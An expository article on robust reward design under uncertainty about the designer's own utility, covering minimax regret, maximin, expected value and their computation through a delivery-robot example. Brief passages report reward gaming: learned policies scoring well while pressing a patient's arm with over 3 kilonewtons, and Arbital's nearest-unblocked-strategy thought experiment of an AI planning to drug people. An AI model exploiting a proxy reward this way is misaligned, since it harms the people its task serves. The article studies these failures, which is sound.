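# Minimax-regret and robust reward design when designers are uncertain of their own utility

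## The problem of writing a reward without knowing one's own utility

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function that assigns a number to each action an agent can take in each situation, and a learning algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the largest total. That behaviour is only as good as the reward function, and designers often do not know exactly what they value, or cannot put it into numbers when they do. In robust reward design, the designer considers every utility function that might be right and looks for behaviour that does tolerably well under all of them. A common rule is minimax regret, which selects the behaviour whose worst shortfall from the best possible result, across these utility functions, is smallest.

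### Policies, visitation frequencies and value

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by five components: a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ to the power t.

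For example, a robot's task might be to reach a target. It can take a short route of 4 steps, 2 of them over unfamiliar terrain, or a long route of 8 steps on dirt, or it can stay where it is. The robot receives a reward of g for arriving, −1 for each step, and w for each unfamiliar cell, where w is zero or negative. The trip is short enough to ignore discounting.

| Option | Arrivals | Steps | Unfamiliar cells | Value |
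|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 1 | 4 | 2 | g − 4 + 2w |
| Long route | 1 | 8 | 0 | g − 8 |
| Staying put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three columns of counts describe how the robot moves. The designer's preferences enter only through the weights g, −1 and w, and an option's value is the weighted sum of its counts.

The same separation holds in every Markov decision process. The visitation frequency f(s, a) of a policy is the total discounted probability of being in state s and taking action a there. If γ is 0.9 and a policy is certain to take some action in some state at the first step and again at the third, and at no other time, the frequency of that pair is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. Now write out the value of the policy: at each step t, sum r(s, a) over all pairs, weighted by γ to the power t and by the probability that the pair occurs at t. Since r(s, a) does not change with t, all the weights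 on one pair can go into a single bracket, and that bracket is f(s, a). So the value is the sum over all pairs of r(s, a) times f(s, a), which Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, write as r · f, the product of two vectors. (Chen and colleagues scale the frequencies by 1 − γ so that they sum to one, in which case the product has to be divided by 1 − γ again. Other authors call f the occupancy measure.)

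A list of non-negative numbers is a possible f only if, for each state, the frequencies of all actions add up to the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it from every state, including itself. These conditions are linear, and any f that meets them corresponds to a policy, in which the probability of action a in state s is f(s, a) divided by the total for s. Because f depends only on the world and the policy, a designer who is unsure of r can calculate a policy's f once and use it for every reward they might turn out to have.

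### True utility and proxy reward

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that the formalism takes r as given without specifying where it comes from. In practice, a designer writes r, and the agent optimises it. This written function is the proxy reward. It is distinct from the true utility, which is what the designer actually values and may be unable to state in full.

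Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the gap with an engineer who expects her robot to meet only grass and dirt. She writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass, then deploys the robot in a place with lava, which she would have penalised had she thought of it. This is an omission, meaning that something that matters to the true utility has no term, or a wrong default value, in the proxy. The same problem can affect the robot in the table above. Let g be 10, and suppose the designer forgets about the terrain, which amounts to writing w = 0. Under the proxy the short route is worth 6 and the long one 2, so the robot takes the short route. That is the right choice if the terrain is harmless. If the true w is −6, however, the short route is worth −6 and the long one is still worth 2, so the robot does 8 units worse than it could have, and its proxy score gives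 no sign of the loss.

A proxy reward can usefully differ from the true utility. Designers may deliberately reward a robot for moving its gripper closer to an object, for instance, because a reward for success alone can be too rare to learn from. The proxy should be judged by how the resulting behaviour fares under the true utility, and even recent methods often do poorly on that test. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which language models write reward code, train a policy on it and revise the code. One robot trained to scratch a patient's itch scored at least 75% on the benchmark's reference reward, but at one moment it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. On simulated walking and crawling, 9 of 67 learned policies reached the same threshold, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. There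 were only two raters, both authors of the paper, but two hand-scripted policies, which hopped facing backwards or rocked in place, scored about as well, showing that the benchmark's reward can be gamed even without learning.

### Why rewards are hard to specify

Regan and Boutilier give three reasons why specifying a reward is difficult. One is that the designer has to turn preferences into exact numbers, and decision analysts have long known that people are bad at this. For example, most people can say they would rather the robot avoided unfamiliar terrain, but few could say whether crossing one cell of it is as bad as two extra steps or six.

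In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), eleven people with advanced degrees who use reinforcement learning in their work tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Five of them saw only the total reward that their weights gave to each of a set of recorded landings. They adjusted the weights about 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts. The other six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with an expert's preferences between landings. They made 44 adjustments on average, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts. The groups were tiny and the error bars wide. The task was hard even though the researchers had supplied the features, which they assumed were sufficient, and the expert had supplied the preferences. Designers usually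 have to choose the features and work out their own preferences as well.

Another reason is the number of rewards, since in principle every pair of state and action needs one. Regan and Boutilier give the modest example of allocating three units of computing resource between two servers, each with three levels of demand. This problem has 90 states and 10 actions, so it needs 900 rewards. Designers avoid specifying them all by scoring a handful of features, as the routing example does with arrivals, steps and unfamiliar cells. But anything without a feature then gets a weight of zero by default, which is one way omissions arise.

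The remaining reason is that people confuse immediate reward with long-term value. A state can seem good in itself when it is good only because of where it leads. Someone asked how desirable the unfamiliar cells are may well say "quite desirable" because the quickest way to the target runs through them. The step cost already rewards the shorter route, so a bonus on the cells would count that benefit twice. If the bonus were larger than 1 per cell, a robot free to wander would do best by walking in circles there. Regan and Boutilier's own method deals with imprecise numbers but does not resolve this confusion.

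### The best-responding agent

What a wrong number costs depends on what the agent does with it. The standard assumption is a best-responding agent, one that picks a policy with the highest value under the reward it receives: of all achievable frequency vectors f, it takes one that makes r · f largest. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, study a designer who faces such an agent, and they draw attention to two awkward properties. There may be several best responses, and the response can jump when the reward moves only slightly. With g at 10, the robot shows both. If the proxy sets w at −2, the routes are worth 2 each and the reward does not settle which one the robot takes. At −1.9 it goes short and at −2.1 it goes long, and if the true w is −6, that sliver of a difference in the proxy is worth 8 units to the designer. (Wu and colleagues'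 designer knows her own payoff and is unsure about the agent. A designer unsure of her own utility has the opposite trouble, but the jumps are the same.)

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains why designers who add a penalty each time they see bad behaviour may never finish. Suppose programmers give a capable AI system the goal of making people happy and find it planning to administer heroin. If they attach a large penalty to heroin, the best remaining plan is cocaine. If they penalise every prohibited drug, the system turns to research on a new, unlisted one. If they forbid the system to drug people, it plans to pay humans to do so. Each time, the optimum moves to the nearest unblocked strategy, the option most like the forbidden one that the new prohibition does not cover.

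The argument depends on three conditions. The system must be searching for whatever best meets a criterion, so that blocking one answer can lead it to a similar one. The designers must be unable to state exactly what is valuable. And the space of options must be too rich to check in full. A ban on the centre square works in noughts and crosses because anyone can verify that no other square is equivalent to it. The heroin case is a thought experiment, and Arbital offers little evidence beyond the example of people who, when a law bans a profitable practice, switch to a similar one that barely complies.

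Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment on the entry that reasonable people would not build a system to maximise one thing minus an ad hoc list of exceptions, because the design looks hopeless from the outset. He accepted the mechanism and took it as an argument against building systems that way at all. The reply was that advanced agents will probably end up maximising something over a rich space of options, whatever their designers intend. That dispute is about future architectures, and argument alone cannot settle it. For reward design, the more useful part is Christiano's suggestion that if you cannot explicitly define what you want, you should not build something that maximises an explicit definition.

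### Representing the uncertainty

One way to follow that advice is to keep a feasible set, the set of all candidate utilities that the designer has not yet ruled out. We consider two such sets for the robot. In case A, the designer knows that g is 10 and that w lies between −6 and 0. The short route is worth 6 + 2w, which ranges from −6 to 6, and the long route is always worth 2. The short route is better than the long one only when w is above −2, and staying put is never best. In case B, the designer is also unsure how much the delivery matters, and g may lie anywhere between 4 and 10. The long route is worth g − 8, which can now be negative, and staying put is best for some candidates.

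Regan and Boutilier describe a feasible set by linear inequalities on the rewards. These can come from the designer's initial bounds, answers to questions, or observed human behaviour. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, constrain the weights on a few features in much the same way. Each preference between two courses of events defines a plane through the set of possible weights and rules out those on one side. If a designer prefers the long route to the short one, then g − 8 exceeds g − 4 + 2w, so w is below −2 whatever the value of g. These exclusions are permanent, so one careless answer can remove the true utility from the set.

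The alternative is a probability distribution over candidate utilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use one, treating the reward the designer wrote as evidence about the one they meant. A distribution holds more information than a set. Two designers may agree that w lies between −6 and 0, while one thinks all values equally likely and the other is fairly confident that the ground is harmless and puts the average at −0.5. The short route then has an expected value of 0 for the first designer and 5 for the second, even though both have the same feasible set. But someone has to supply the probabilities, and a designer who cannot put a number on w may have no better idea of how likely each number is. Neither representation helps with a utility that it leaves out, and Case A contains w only because someone thought of the terrain.

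Approaches also differ in whether the agent or the designer handles the uncertainty once the robot sets off. The agent can receive the whole set or distribution of rewards and plan with it. Regan and Boutilier compute policies from a feasible set, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have their robot plan cautiously against rewards drawn from the distribution. Alternatively, the designer can keep the uncertainty and use it to choose one proxy reward, which a best-responding agent then optimises. For example, a designer in case A who worries about the terrain could write w = −3 and get the long route.

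The second arrangement fits ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses a single reward function, but it gives the designer fewer policies to choose from. An agent that plans with the whole set can follow any policy, such as taking the short route one time in three. An agent with a single reward will mix the routes only if the proxy makes them exactly equal, and even then the proxy doesn't determine how often the agent takes each one. The agent also has no information about the designer's uncertainty, so the robot that received w = −3 treats each cell of unfamiliar ground as having a reward of −3 and has no reason to stop and ask.

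## Decision rules for a set of possible utilities

A designer with a feasible set of utilities still needs a rule for weighing them when choosing a policy, because the best policy under one utility is often a poor one under another. The main rules are minimax regret, maximin and expected value, and for the delivery robot they can lead to three different choices.

### Minimax regret, maximin and expected value

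Regan and Boutilier define minimax regret in three stages. Begin with one policy, written as its visitation frequencies f, and one candidate utility r. The regret of the policy under that candidate is the value lost by following it instead of the best policy for r:

R(f, r) = max over h of (r · h) − r · f

Here h ranges over the frequencies of every policy the agent could follow. Regret is zero when f is itself a best policy for r and positive otherwise. Next, hold the policy fixed and let the candidate vary over the feasible set, U. The largest regret is the policy's maximum regret:

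MR(f, U) = max over r in U of R(f, r)

Finally, compare the policies and choose one whose maximum regret is smallest:

MMR(U) = min over f of MR(f, U)

One can picture this as a game in which the designer picks a policy, and an adversary who has seen the policy picks the candidate utility that makes it look worst. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, describe the result as the choice one would regret least if an adversary selected the user's utility. The adversary is a hypothetical device for getting a bound that holds whatever the designer's values turn out to be.

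The word "regret" can mislead. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) preferred "loss" because "regret" is emotional and suggests that people always find out how much they lost by their choice. The robot's designer, for example, may never learn whether the ground was fragile.

Under maximin, the designer compares policies by their worst value:

max over f of min over r in U of (r · f)

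Under maximin, the choice tends to depend on whichever candidate utility gives every policy a low value, even if the policies' values hardly differ under that candidate. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, give an example with two possible states of the world. Option A is worth 0 in the first state and 20 in the second, while option B is worth 1 and 10. Maximin selects B, which is better by 1 in the first state and worse by 10 in the second. Minimax regret selects A, because A's maximum regret is 1 and B's is 10. If B were worth 19.5 in the second state instead of 10, its maximum regret would be only 0.5 and both rules would select it.

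Expected value needs a probability P(r) for each candidate. The designer chooses the policy with the highest average value:

max over f of the sum over r of P(r) × (r · f)

Since value is linear in the reward, this sum equals the value of f under the average reward. A designer who follows this rule can therefore work out the average weights and optimise them as if they were certain. The spread around the average makes no difference. (There are intermediate rules, such as conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which averages over the worst given fraction of outcomes.)

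### What the rules guarantee

Suppose the designer has chosen a policy f with maximum regret δ over the feasible set, and the true utility r* is in that set. No policy does better under r* than the best policy for r*, which beats f by R(f, r*). That regret is at most δ, so no policy beats f by more than δ under r*. Every policy has such a bound, equal to its own maximum regret, and minimax regret selects the policy with the smallest bound. The argument uses no probabilities, but it fails if r* is outside the set.

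The regret bound limits how far a policy falls short of the best available result, which may itself be poor. A maximin policy guarantees a minimum value under every candidate utility, and no other policy guarantees a higher one. A policy that maximizes expected value does best on average, by the designer's own probabilities, but it has neither guarantee and can do very badly under a particular candidate.

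### Three choices in case B

In case B, g lies between 4 and 10 and w between −6 and 0. Suppose for now that the robot must take one option outright.

The short route has its largest regret, 12, when the delivery is worth little and the ground is fragile. With g at 4 and w at −6, the route is worth −12, while staying put is worth 0. The long route has a regret of 4 if the ground is harmless, because the short route would have been 4 better, or if g is only 4, because staying put would have been 4 better. Staying put has its largest regret, 6, when g is 10 and the ground is harmless, because the short route would have earned 6.

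To apply the expected-value rule, suppose the designer puts the mean of g at 7 and thinks there is a 10% chance that w is −6 and a 90% chance that it is 0. The mean of w is then −0.6.

| Option | Value | Worst value | Maximum regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | g − 4 + 2w | −12 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Long route | g − 8 | −4 | 4 | −1 |
| Staying put | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

A designer who follows minimax regret sends the robot by the long route. A designer who follows maximin leaves it at home, and one who maximises expected value sends it by the short route.

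The long route has the lowest expected value of the three. As long as the mean of g is 7, no change in the chance of fragile ground can give it the highest, because staying put becomes the best option once that chance rises above 25%. The long route is attractive only as a hedge for a designer who does not trust the probabilities.

Maximin looks worse if the designer raises the upper limit on g from 10 to 100. The worst-case values would not change, so the robot would still stay at home, although doing so could now forgo 96 units. The maximum regret of the long route would still be 4. A maximin designer who can choose to do nothing will do so whenever a task has a cost and might be worth less than that cost.

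Savage also objected that maximin can lead people to ignore evidence. In his example, a person suspects that a ladder is defective. Replacing it is worth −1 whether or not it is defective, while using it is worth 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is not. A free test is right nine times in ten. If the ladder is defective, relying on the test is worth −1.9 on average, which is worse than the −1 from replacing it, so a maximin chooser replaces the ladder whatever the test shows. Under minimax regret the test is useful, because relying on it has a maximum regret of 0.9, while replacing the ladder regardless has a maximum regret of 2. Savage called maximin "utterly untenable for statistics" on these grounds, and he thought critics who found minimax rules too pessimistic were really objecting to maximin.

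The economist Leonid Hurwicz worked on a less pessimistic variant in 1951, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). The designer scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst values, and a more optimistic designer puts more weight on the best. In case B, the best values are 6, 2 and 0. The short route wins if the weight on the best value is above two thirds, and staying put wins if it is below. The long route never wins outright because this score, like maximin, ignores what the other options would have given the designer under each candidate utility.

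### Mixing the routes in case A

The robot could also toss a weighted coin before it sets out. In case A, where only w is uncertain, the short route is worth 6 + 2w and the long one 2. Let p be the probability of taking the short route. If the ground is harmless (w = 0), the short route is 4 better than the long one, so the regret is 4(1 − p). If w is −6, the long route is 8 better, so the regret is 8p. Values of w between these extremes give smaller regrets. Staying put is always 2 worse than the long route, so it gets zero probability.

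Raising p reduces one regret and increases the other, so the maximum is smallest where they are equal, at p = 1/3. Both regrets are then 8/3. The maximum is 4 if the robot always takes the long route and 8 if it always takes the short one, so taking the short route one time in three gives a lower maximum regret than either.

A maximin designer would not use this mixture, because its worst value is 2 − 8p, which is highest when p is 0. Mixing also does not help a designer who maximises expected value because, as Savage points out, an average of several numbers cannot exceed the largest of them.

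The 8/3 is an average over the coin toss. If the coin sends the robot the short way and w is −6, the loss on that trip is still 8. The average is more useful to a designer whose robots will make many trips than to one who will toss the coin once.

Even under minimax regret, mixing does not always help. Case B includes one candidate with g at 4 and w at −6, and another with g at 10 and w at 0. If these are weighted one third and two thirds respectively, each of the three options averages 0, and so does any mixture of them. A designer who knew which candidate was true would get 0 under the first and 6 under the second, a weighted average of 4. Every policy therefore has an average regret of 4 over these two candidates, so its maximum regret is at least 4. The long route already has a maximum regret of 4 without mixing.

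### The choice depends on the menu

Now suppose that in case B someone fences off the short route, which the robot was not going to take. The maximum regret of staying put falls from 6 to 2, because the most the robot can now forgo is the long route's value when g is 10. The long route still has a maximum regret of 4, since the trip may not be worth making, so a robot that minimises maximum regret now stays put.

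Under maximin and expected value, each option's score depends on that option alone, so neither rule behaves this way. Herman Chernoff raised the objection against minimax regret in the 1950s, and Savage illustrated it with a customer who tells the butcher that, since the butcher has geese, the customer will have a duck instead of a chicken. The objection rests on the principle that an option chosen from a large menu should still be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. Exercises from the University of Washington call this principle Chernoff's condition, or Sen's α, and mention that some decision theorists defend it.

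Savage accepted that it would be absurd to call the minimax-regret option the best one available, but replied that nobody he knew of did so. People use the rule when they have no workable notion of "best". To avoid the problem, a person would need a consistent ranking of all options. If that ranking also respected the sure-thing principle (roughly, that someone who would prefer an option whether or not an event happens should prefer it before finding out), it would in practice define probabilities for them. Maximin gives a consistent ranking but violates the principle. A designer without probabilities therefore has to give up either the consistent ranking or the sure-thing principle.

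He also suggested thinking of the rule as a compromise within a group. Suppose a banquet committee is about to agree on chicken, learns that goose is available, and settles on duck. This would not seem strange, since the new option changes what the members have to give up. Savage's committee members share a utility function and disagree about probabilities, but the calculation needs only a list of values for each member, which a candidate utility can provide. In case B, when the short route is closed, the member who values the delivery at 10 and thinks the ground is harmless loses only 2 if the robot stays at home. When the short route is open, that loss rises to 6, and the long route becomes the compromise.

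This is a reasonable defence of the flip, but it does not remove the practical difficulty. In a Markov decision process, the menu is the set of all achievable policies, so giving the robot a new action may change which of the old policies minimises maximum regret. The designer should compute regret against policies the robot could actually follow.

### Scale and constants

Savage and Chernoff considered people who know what they value but are unsure of the facts. Such a person has one utility function, so a loss of 4 means the same thing whatever the facts turn out to be. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, applied minimax regret to uncertain utilities, and remarked that decision analysts did not seem to have considered this use. This use creates a new problem, because a utility function has no natural unit. If the designer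 multiplies every value under one candidate utility function by ten, its ranking of all policies and all gambles between them stays the same, but every regret under it becomes ten times larger.

In case A, multiplying the utility of the candidate w = −6 by 10 raises the regret from taking the short route with probability p from 8p to 80p. Setting 80p equal to 4(1 − p) gives p = 1/21. The robot's share of short trips therefore falls from 1/3 to 1/21, although the rescaled candidate represents the same preferences.

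Giving the candidates a common unit prevents arbitrary rescaling, but the choice of unit can change the answer. In the routing example, all the candidates subtract 1 for each step, so regret is a number of steps, and multiplying one candidate by ten would break the shared unit. Wang and Boutilier instead keep every utility between 0 and 1, and when they question the user they assume a known best and a known worst outcome. If the designer rescales each candidate in case A so that its best option scores 1 and its worst 0, the robot should take the short route two times in five instead of one in three. By choosing a unit, the designer decides how much a loss under one candidate counts against a loss under another, and cannot make that decision by mathematics.

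Other rules have the same scale problem, so it is not a reason to prefer one of these rules to another. If w = −6 and w = 0 are the only candidates, expected value favors the short route in case A when the chance of w = −6 is below 1/3. After the same multiplication by ten, the chance has to be below 1/21, so a designer who puts it at 10% switches to the long route. *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* (Boutilier, 2003) warns that choices based on a distribution over utility functions are sensitive to how each function is represented. Maximin gives the same choice in case A before and after the change, but rescaling can change its choice in other cases. It prefers an option worth 2 under one candidate and 3 under another to an option worth 4 and 1, but multiplying the second candidate by ten reverses that preference.

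Adding a constant to a candidate utility does not change regret, because regret is the difference between two values under the same candidate and the constant cancels. In an example from Savage, a person must guess which of three coins is the odd one out, and pays a tax of 10 if that coin is a penny or receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime. The guess has no effect on the tax or the bonus, so neither affects the regret.

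Adding a constant to one candidate utility can change a maximin choice. Suppose the only candidates are the two ends of case A, w = 0 and w = −6, and that under the second the designer also receives 20 whatever the robot does. The short route, the long route and staying put are then worth 14, 22 and 20 under that candidate, so their worst values over both candidates are 6, 2 and 0. A maximin designer switches from the long route to the short one because of a payment that does not depend on the route. Lecture slides from TU Delft (2010) call the condition that forbids this "bonus invariance" and note that maximin and Hurwicz's rule both violate it. Expected value satisfies it, because the payment raises every option's average equally.

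### The axioms behind the rules

The contrast between menus and constants extends beyond these examples. In *Games Against Nature*, the mathematician John Milnor (1951) compared such rules by the axioms each one satisfies, and many later treatments start from his list. He may not have originated the list. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, Hurwicz had characterised his own rule before Milnor's paper came out, using axioms from a discussion paper by Chernoff.

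Puppe and Schlag restate the results for maximin and minimax regret, replacing one of Milnor's axioms, which they found unintuitive, with one of Chernoff's. In terms of candidate utilities, the two rules share six properties. Each gives a complete and consistent ranking within a menu. Relabelling the options or candidates does not change the ranking, nor does listing a candidate twice. An option that is better under every candidate ranks higher. If two options rank equally, a fair coin toss between them ranks at least as high. The ranking is continuous, so arbitrarily small changes in value cannot reverse a strict preference.

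The rules differ on two further conditions, a menu condition about adding options and a mixing condition. Maximin is the only rule with the six properties whose ranking stays the same when any option is added and when every option is mixed with the same sure outcome. Minimax regret is the only one that satisfies a weaker menu condition and a stronger mixing condition. Its ranking stays the same when the added option is not the sole best under any candidate, and when every option is mixed with a common prospect whose value differs between candidates. The stronger mixing condition is why constants cancel. The short route in case B is the sole best option when the ground is harmless and g is above 4, so the weaker menu condition does not guarantee that the ranking stays the same when someone fences the route off.

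No rule with the six properties can therefore satisfy both of the stronger conditions. Such a rule would have to be maximin, which fails the stronger mixing condition, as the payment of 20 showed. Expected value satisfies both but violates one of the six. Its ranking depends on how the candidates are labelled if their probabilities are unequal, and on whether any are duplicated if every listed candidate gets the same probability. In case A, for example, the long route is better by 2 when w = 0 and w = −6 are equally likely. If the designer then splits "harmless" into harmless when dry, when wet and when frozen, and treats the four candidates as equally likely, the short route is better by 1, although the designer has learnt nothing.

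These theorems' support for either rule is open to doubt. Puppe and Schlag show that the uniqueness results need the ranges of possible payoffs to overlap. In a recession, for example, a firm's best possible profit may be lower than its worst in a boom. A rule that ignored recessions would then satisfy the maximin axioms too, because only the relabelling axiom compares payoffs across states, and it doesn't apply if no payoff is possible in both. A designer whose candidate utilities have no common scale faces a similar problem. The results also depend on the exact menu condition. If it requires rankings to stay the same when the added options are never the sole worst, instead of never the sole best, the result is a third rule, maximin joy, which compares each option with the worst available. In case B every option is the worst under some candidate, so this rule cannot choose between them.

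Later work has been less critical of menu dependence. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, unifies several axiomatisations of minimax regret and treats failures of menu independence as the behavioural sign that a person perceives ambiguity. On that reading, the designer who changes course when the fence goes up shows that they have no settled probabilities. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, listed eight properties that no criterion in common use satisfied. An iterated version of minimax regret satisfies them, but only for problems that meet certain conditions, and his counterexamples show that these conditions are necessary for the result to hold in general.

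### When to do without probabilities

One objection to minimax regret is that it ignores what the designer knows about likelihoods. Savage imagined being offered an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Either accepting or declining could leave him 1 unit worse off than the other choice, so the minimax-regret choice is to decide by tossing a fair coin. Writing in 1954, he thought that betting against obsolescence was plainly the better investment.

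Savage still thought the rule reasonable in some circumstances, roughly when its maximum regret is small compared with what serious alternatives could lose in situations that are not wildly implausible. If an adviser then recommends an alternative based on long experience, the person can reply that the alternative risks a much larger loss than their own choice does. Savage might have kept to the rule's choice even if his own probabilities favoured the alternative, because he might not have trusted them enough to act on them. Case A fits his description fairly well, since the maximum regret is 8/3 for the mixture and 8 for the short route. Case B fits less well, since the long route's maximum regret of 4 is not much smaller than the 6 for staying put.

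Savage expected small maximum regrets to come mostly from observations that require few resources. For a designer who is unsure of their own values, the equivalent of such an observation is a question about those values that requires little effort to answer.

The rule also depends heavily on the edges of the feasible set. If the designer of case A lowers the bound on w from −6 to −12 as a precaution, the short route's share falls from 1/3 to 1/6, however far-fetched the new candidates are. Savage saw the same feature in his group version and called it "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion has the same influence however many members hold it. He suggested that whoever applies the rule should admit a wide range of reasonable opinions and leave out those that almost everyone would find absurd. Designers can do the same with candidate utilities, but this still requires a rough judgement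 of probability.

Even with a sensible set, guarding against the worst case can bring a small improvement there and worse results in most other cases. Savage takes an example from the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann, in which someone estimates a coin's chance of heads from a series of tosses and the loss is the square of the error. The usual estimate is the observed proportion of heads. The minimax estimate pulls that proportion slightly towards one half. With 100,000 tosses, the minimax estimate has an advantage of 0.64% if the coin is exactly fair, but the usual estimate is better once the true chance is 0.04 away from one half. Few people would choose the minimax estimate unless they were nearly sure the coin was fair. Savage concluded that the minimax rule was at best a rule of thumb, and in a preface dated 1971 he included minimax rules in a list of "ill-founded" statistical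 devices.

Designers with some idea of the likelihoods need not commit to a single distribution. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, keep a set of probability distributions, attach a weight to each, and minimise the largest weighted regret. Applied to utilities, this method lets a designer give a candidate less weight without excluding it. In case A, if the designer considers only w = −6, with a weight of one half, and w = 0, with full weight, the weighted regrets are 4p and 4(1 − p). The larger of the two is minimised when they are equal, so the robot takes the short route half the time. Multiplying a candidate utility by ten has the same effect as giving it ten times the weight.

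## Computing a minimax-regret policy

In case A, the designer can find the best mixture of routes by setting two regrets equal. Nobody could do that by hand for the server allocation problem, which has 900 unknown rewards. Regan and Boutilier break the search into a series of standard optimisation problems, in which a planner proposes a policy and an adversary looks for the candidate utility under which that policy has the most regret.

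### A linear program with too many constraints

The method needs the feasible set U to be a polytope, a region with flat faces and sharp corners. Any list of linear inequalities that limits every reward from above and below gives one. In case A it is the line segment from w = −6 to w = 0, and in case B it is a rectangle with four corners. The minimax-regret policy then solves this problem:

minimise δ, subject to r · h − r · f ≤ δ for every achievable h and every r in U

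The unknowns are δ and the frequencies f, which must satisfy the linear conditions that make them achievable. For each rival policy h and candidate r, a constraint requires that f fall short of h by at most δ under r. These constraints are linear in f and δ, so the problem is a linear program. Standard software solves ordinary linear programs quickly, but this one has infinitely many constraints.

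Most of these constraints are redundant. For a given r, only the best policy for r matters, because a weaker rival gives a weaker constraint. The only values of r that matter are the corners of the polytope, because r · h − r · f is linear in r for fixed f and h, and a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner. Case A therefore needs two constraints and case B needs four. But if k rewards each have their own upper and lower limit, the polytope has 2^k corners. An MDP with ten states and five actions has 50 rewards, which gives about 10^15 corners.

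### Adding constraints one at a time

Regan and Boutilier avoid listing the corners by using Benders decomposition, which adds constraints only as needed. The method alternates between a master problem and a subproblem. The master problem is the linear program above with a small subset of its constraints. Solving it gives a policy f and a value δ, which can't exceed the true minimax regret because adding the missing constraints can't lower δ. The subproblem computes the maximum regret of f over the whole feasible set and finds the candidate and rival that produce it. If that regret equals δ, f satisfies all the missing constraints and the method stops. Otherwise, the method adds the constraint for that candidate and rival and solves the master problem again.

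In case A, let p be the probability that the robot takes the short route and q the probability that it takes the long route, with the robot staying put otherwise. Suppose the master problem starts with only the constraint δ ≥ 0 and happens to return "stay put".

| Round | Proposed policy | δ | Maximum regret | Worst candidate and its best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay put | 0 | 6 | w = 0, short route |
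| 2 | Short route | 0 | 8 | w = −6, long route |
| 3 | Short 1/3, long 2/3 | 8/3 | 8/3 | Both ends tie |

Round 1 adds the constraint 6 − 6p − 2q ≤ δ, whose left side is the robot's shortfall when the ground is harmless. The master problem can satisfy it with δ = 0 by always sending the robot the short way. Round 2 adds the constraint for fragile ground, 2 + 6p − 2q ≤ δ. Raising q relaxes both constraints, so the robot never stays at home and q = 1 − p. The two shortfalls are then the same regrets we balanced by hand, so the master problem returns the same mixture. The subproblem finds no regret above 8/3, so the method stops.

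The designer can also stop early, because δ is always a lower bound on the minimax regret and the lowest maximum regret among the policies proposed so far is an upper bound. After round 2, the minimax regret lies between 0 and 6. On 20 random MDPs with ten states and five actions, Regan and Boutilier found that the gap between the master problem and the subproblem shrank very quickly in the early rounds.

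### Finding the worst candidate

The master problem is about as easy as an ordinary MDP. The subproblem takes nearly all the computing time, because the adversary chooses both r and h, and the regret contains their product. If V(r) is the value of the best policy under r, the maximum regret of f is the largest value of V(r) − r · f. Since V is the maximum of many linear functions, this difference is convex in r and can have separate peaks at different corners. In case A, the regret of the one-third mixture is 8/3 at both ends of the range and zero at w = −2, where the two routes are equally good. A search that climbs from one starting point may find a low peak and miss a higher one.

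Maximin avoids this problem because its adversary chooses only r, and choosing r is a linear problem once f is fixed. Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (2010) cites a 2009 proof by Huan Xu and Shie Mannor that computing a minimax-regret policy under uncertain rewards is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Methods can still solve many particular problems quickly, or give approximate answers.

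The exact version of the subproblem represents the adversary's policy with a binary variable for each state-action pair, and exactly one variable equals 1 in each state. When a variable is 1, the adversary's value in that state must equal the value of taking that action. When it is 0, a large constant in the constraint removes this requirement. Because the rewards and values are continuous, the subproblem is a mixed-integer program. The number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states, and Regan and Boutilier found the exact method feasible only for small MDPs.

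Regan and Boutilier's faster version, the linear relaxation, lets each switch take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the subproblem into a linear program. A switch with a fractional value can add part of the large constant to the adversary's value, so that value is unreliable, but the reward r found with it is still in the feasible set. They keep r, solve an ordinary MDP to find its best policy, and use that policy as the rival. This gives the true regret of f under r, which is a lower bound on the maximum regret of f because another feasible reward may give f higher regret.

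When the relaxation supplies the constraints, the master problem also gives only a lower bound on the minimax regret, and the method may not converge to the right answer. A cautious designer wants an upper bound, which would limit how much a policy could lose. In tests on random MDPs, averaged over 100 runs, the error in the minimax regret was well under 10%, and the error in the maximum regret did not grow with the number of states. These averages do not bound the error on any one problem. On the server problem, each computation with the relaxation took less than 3 seconds.

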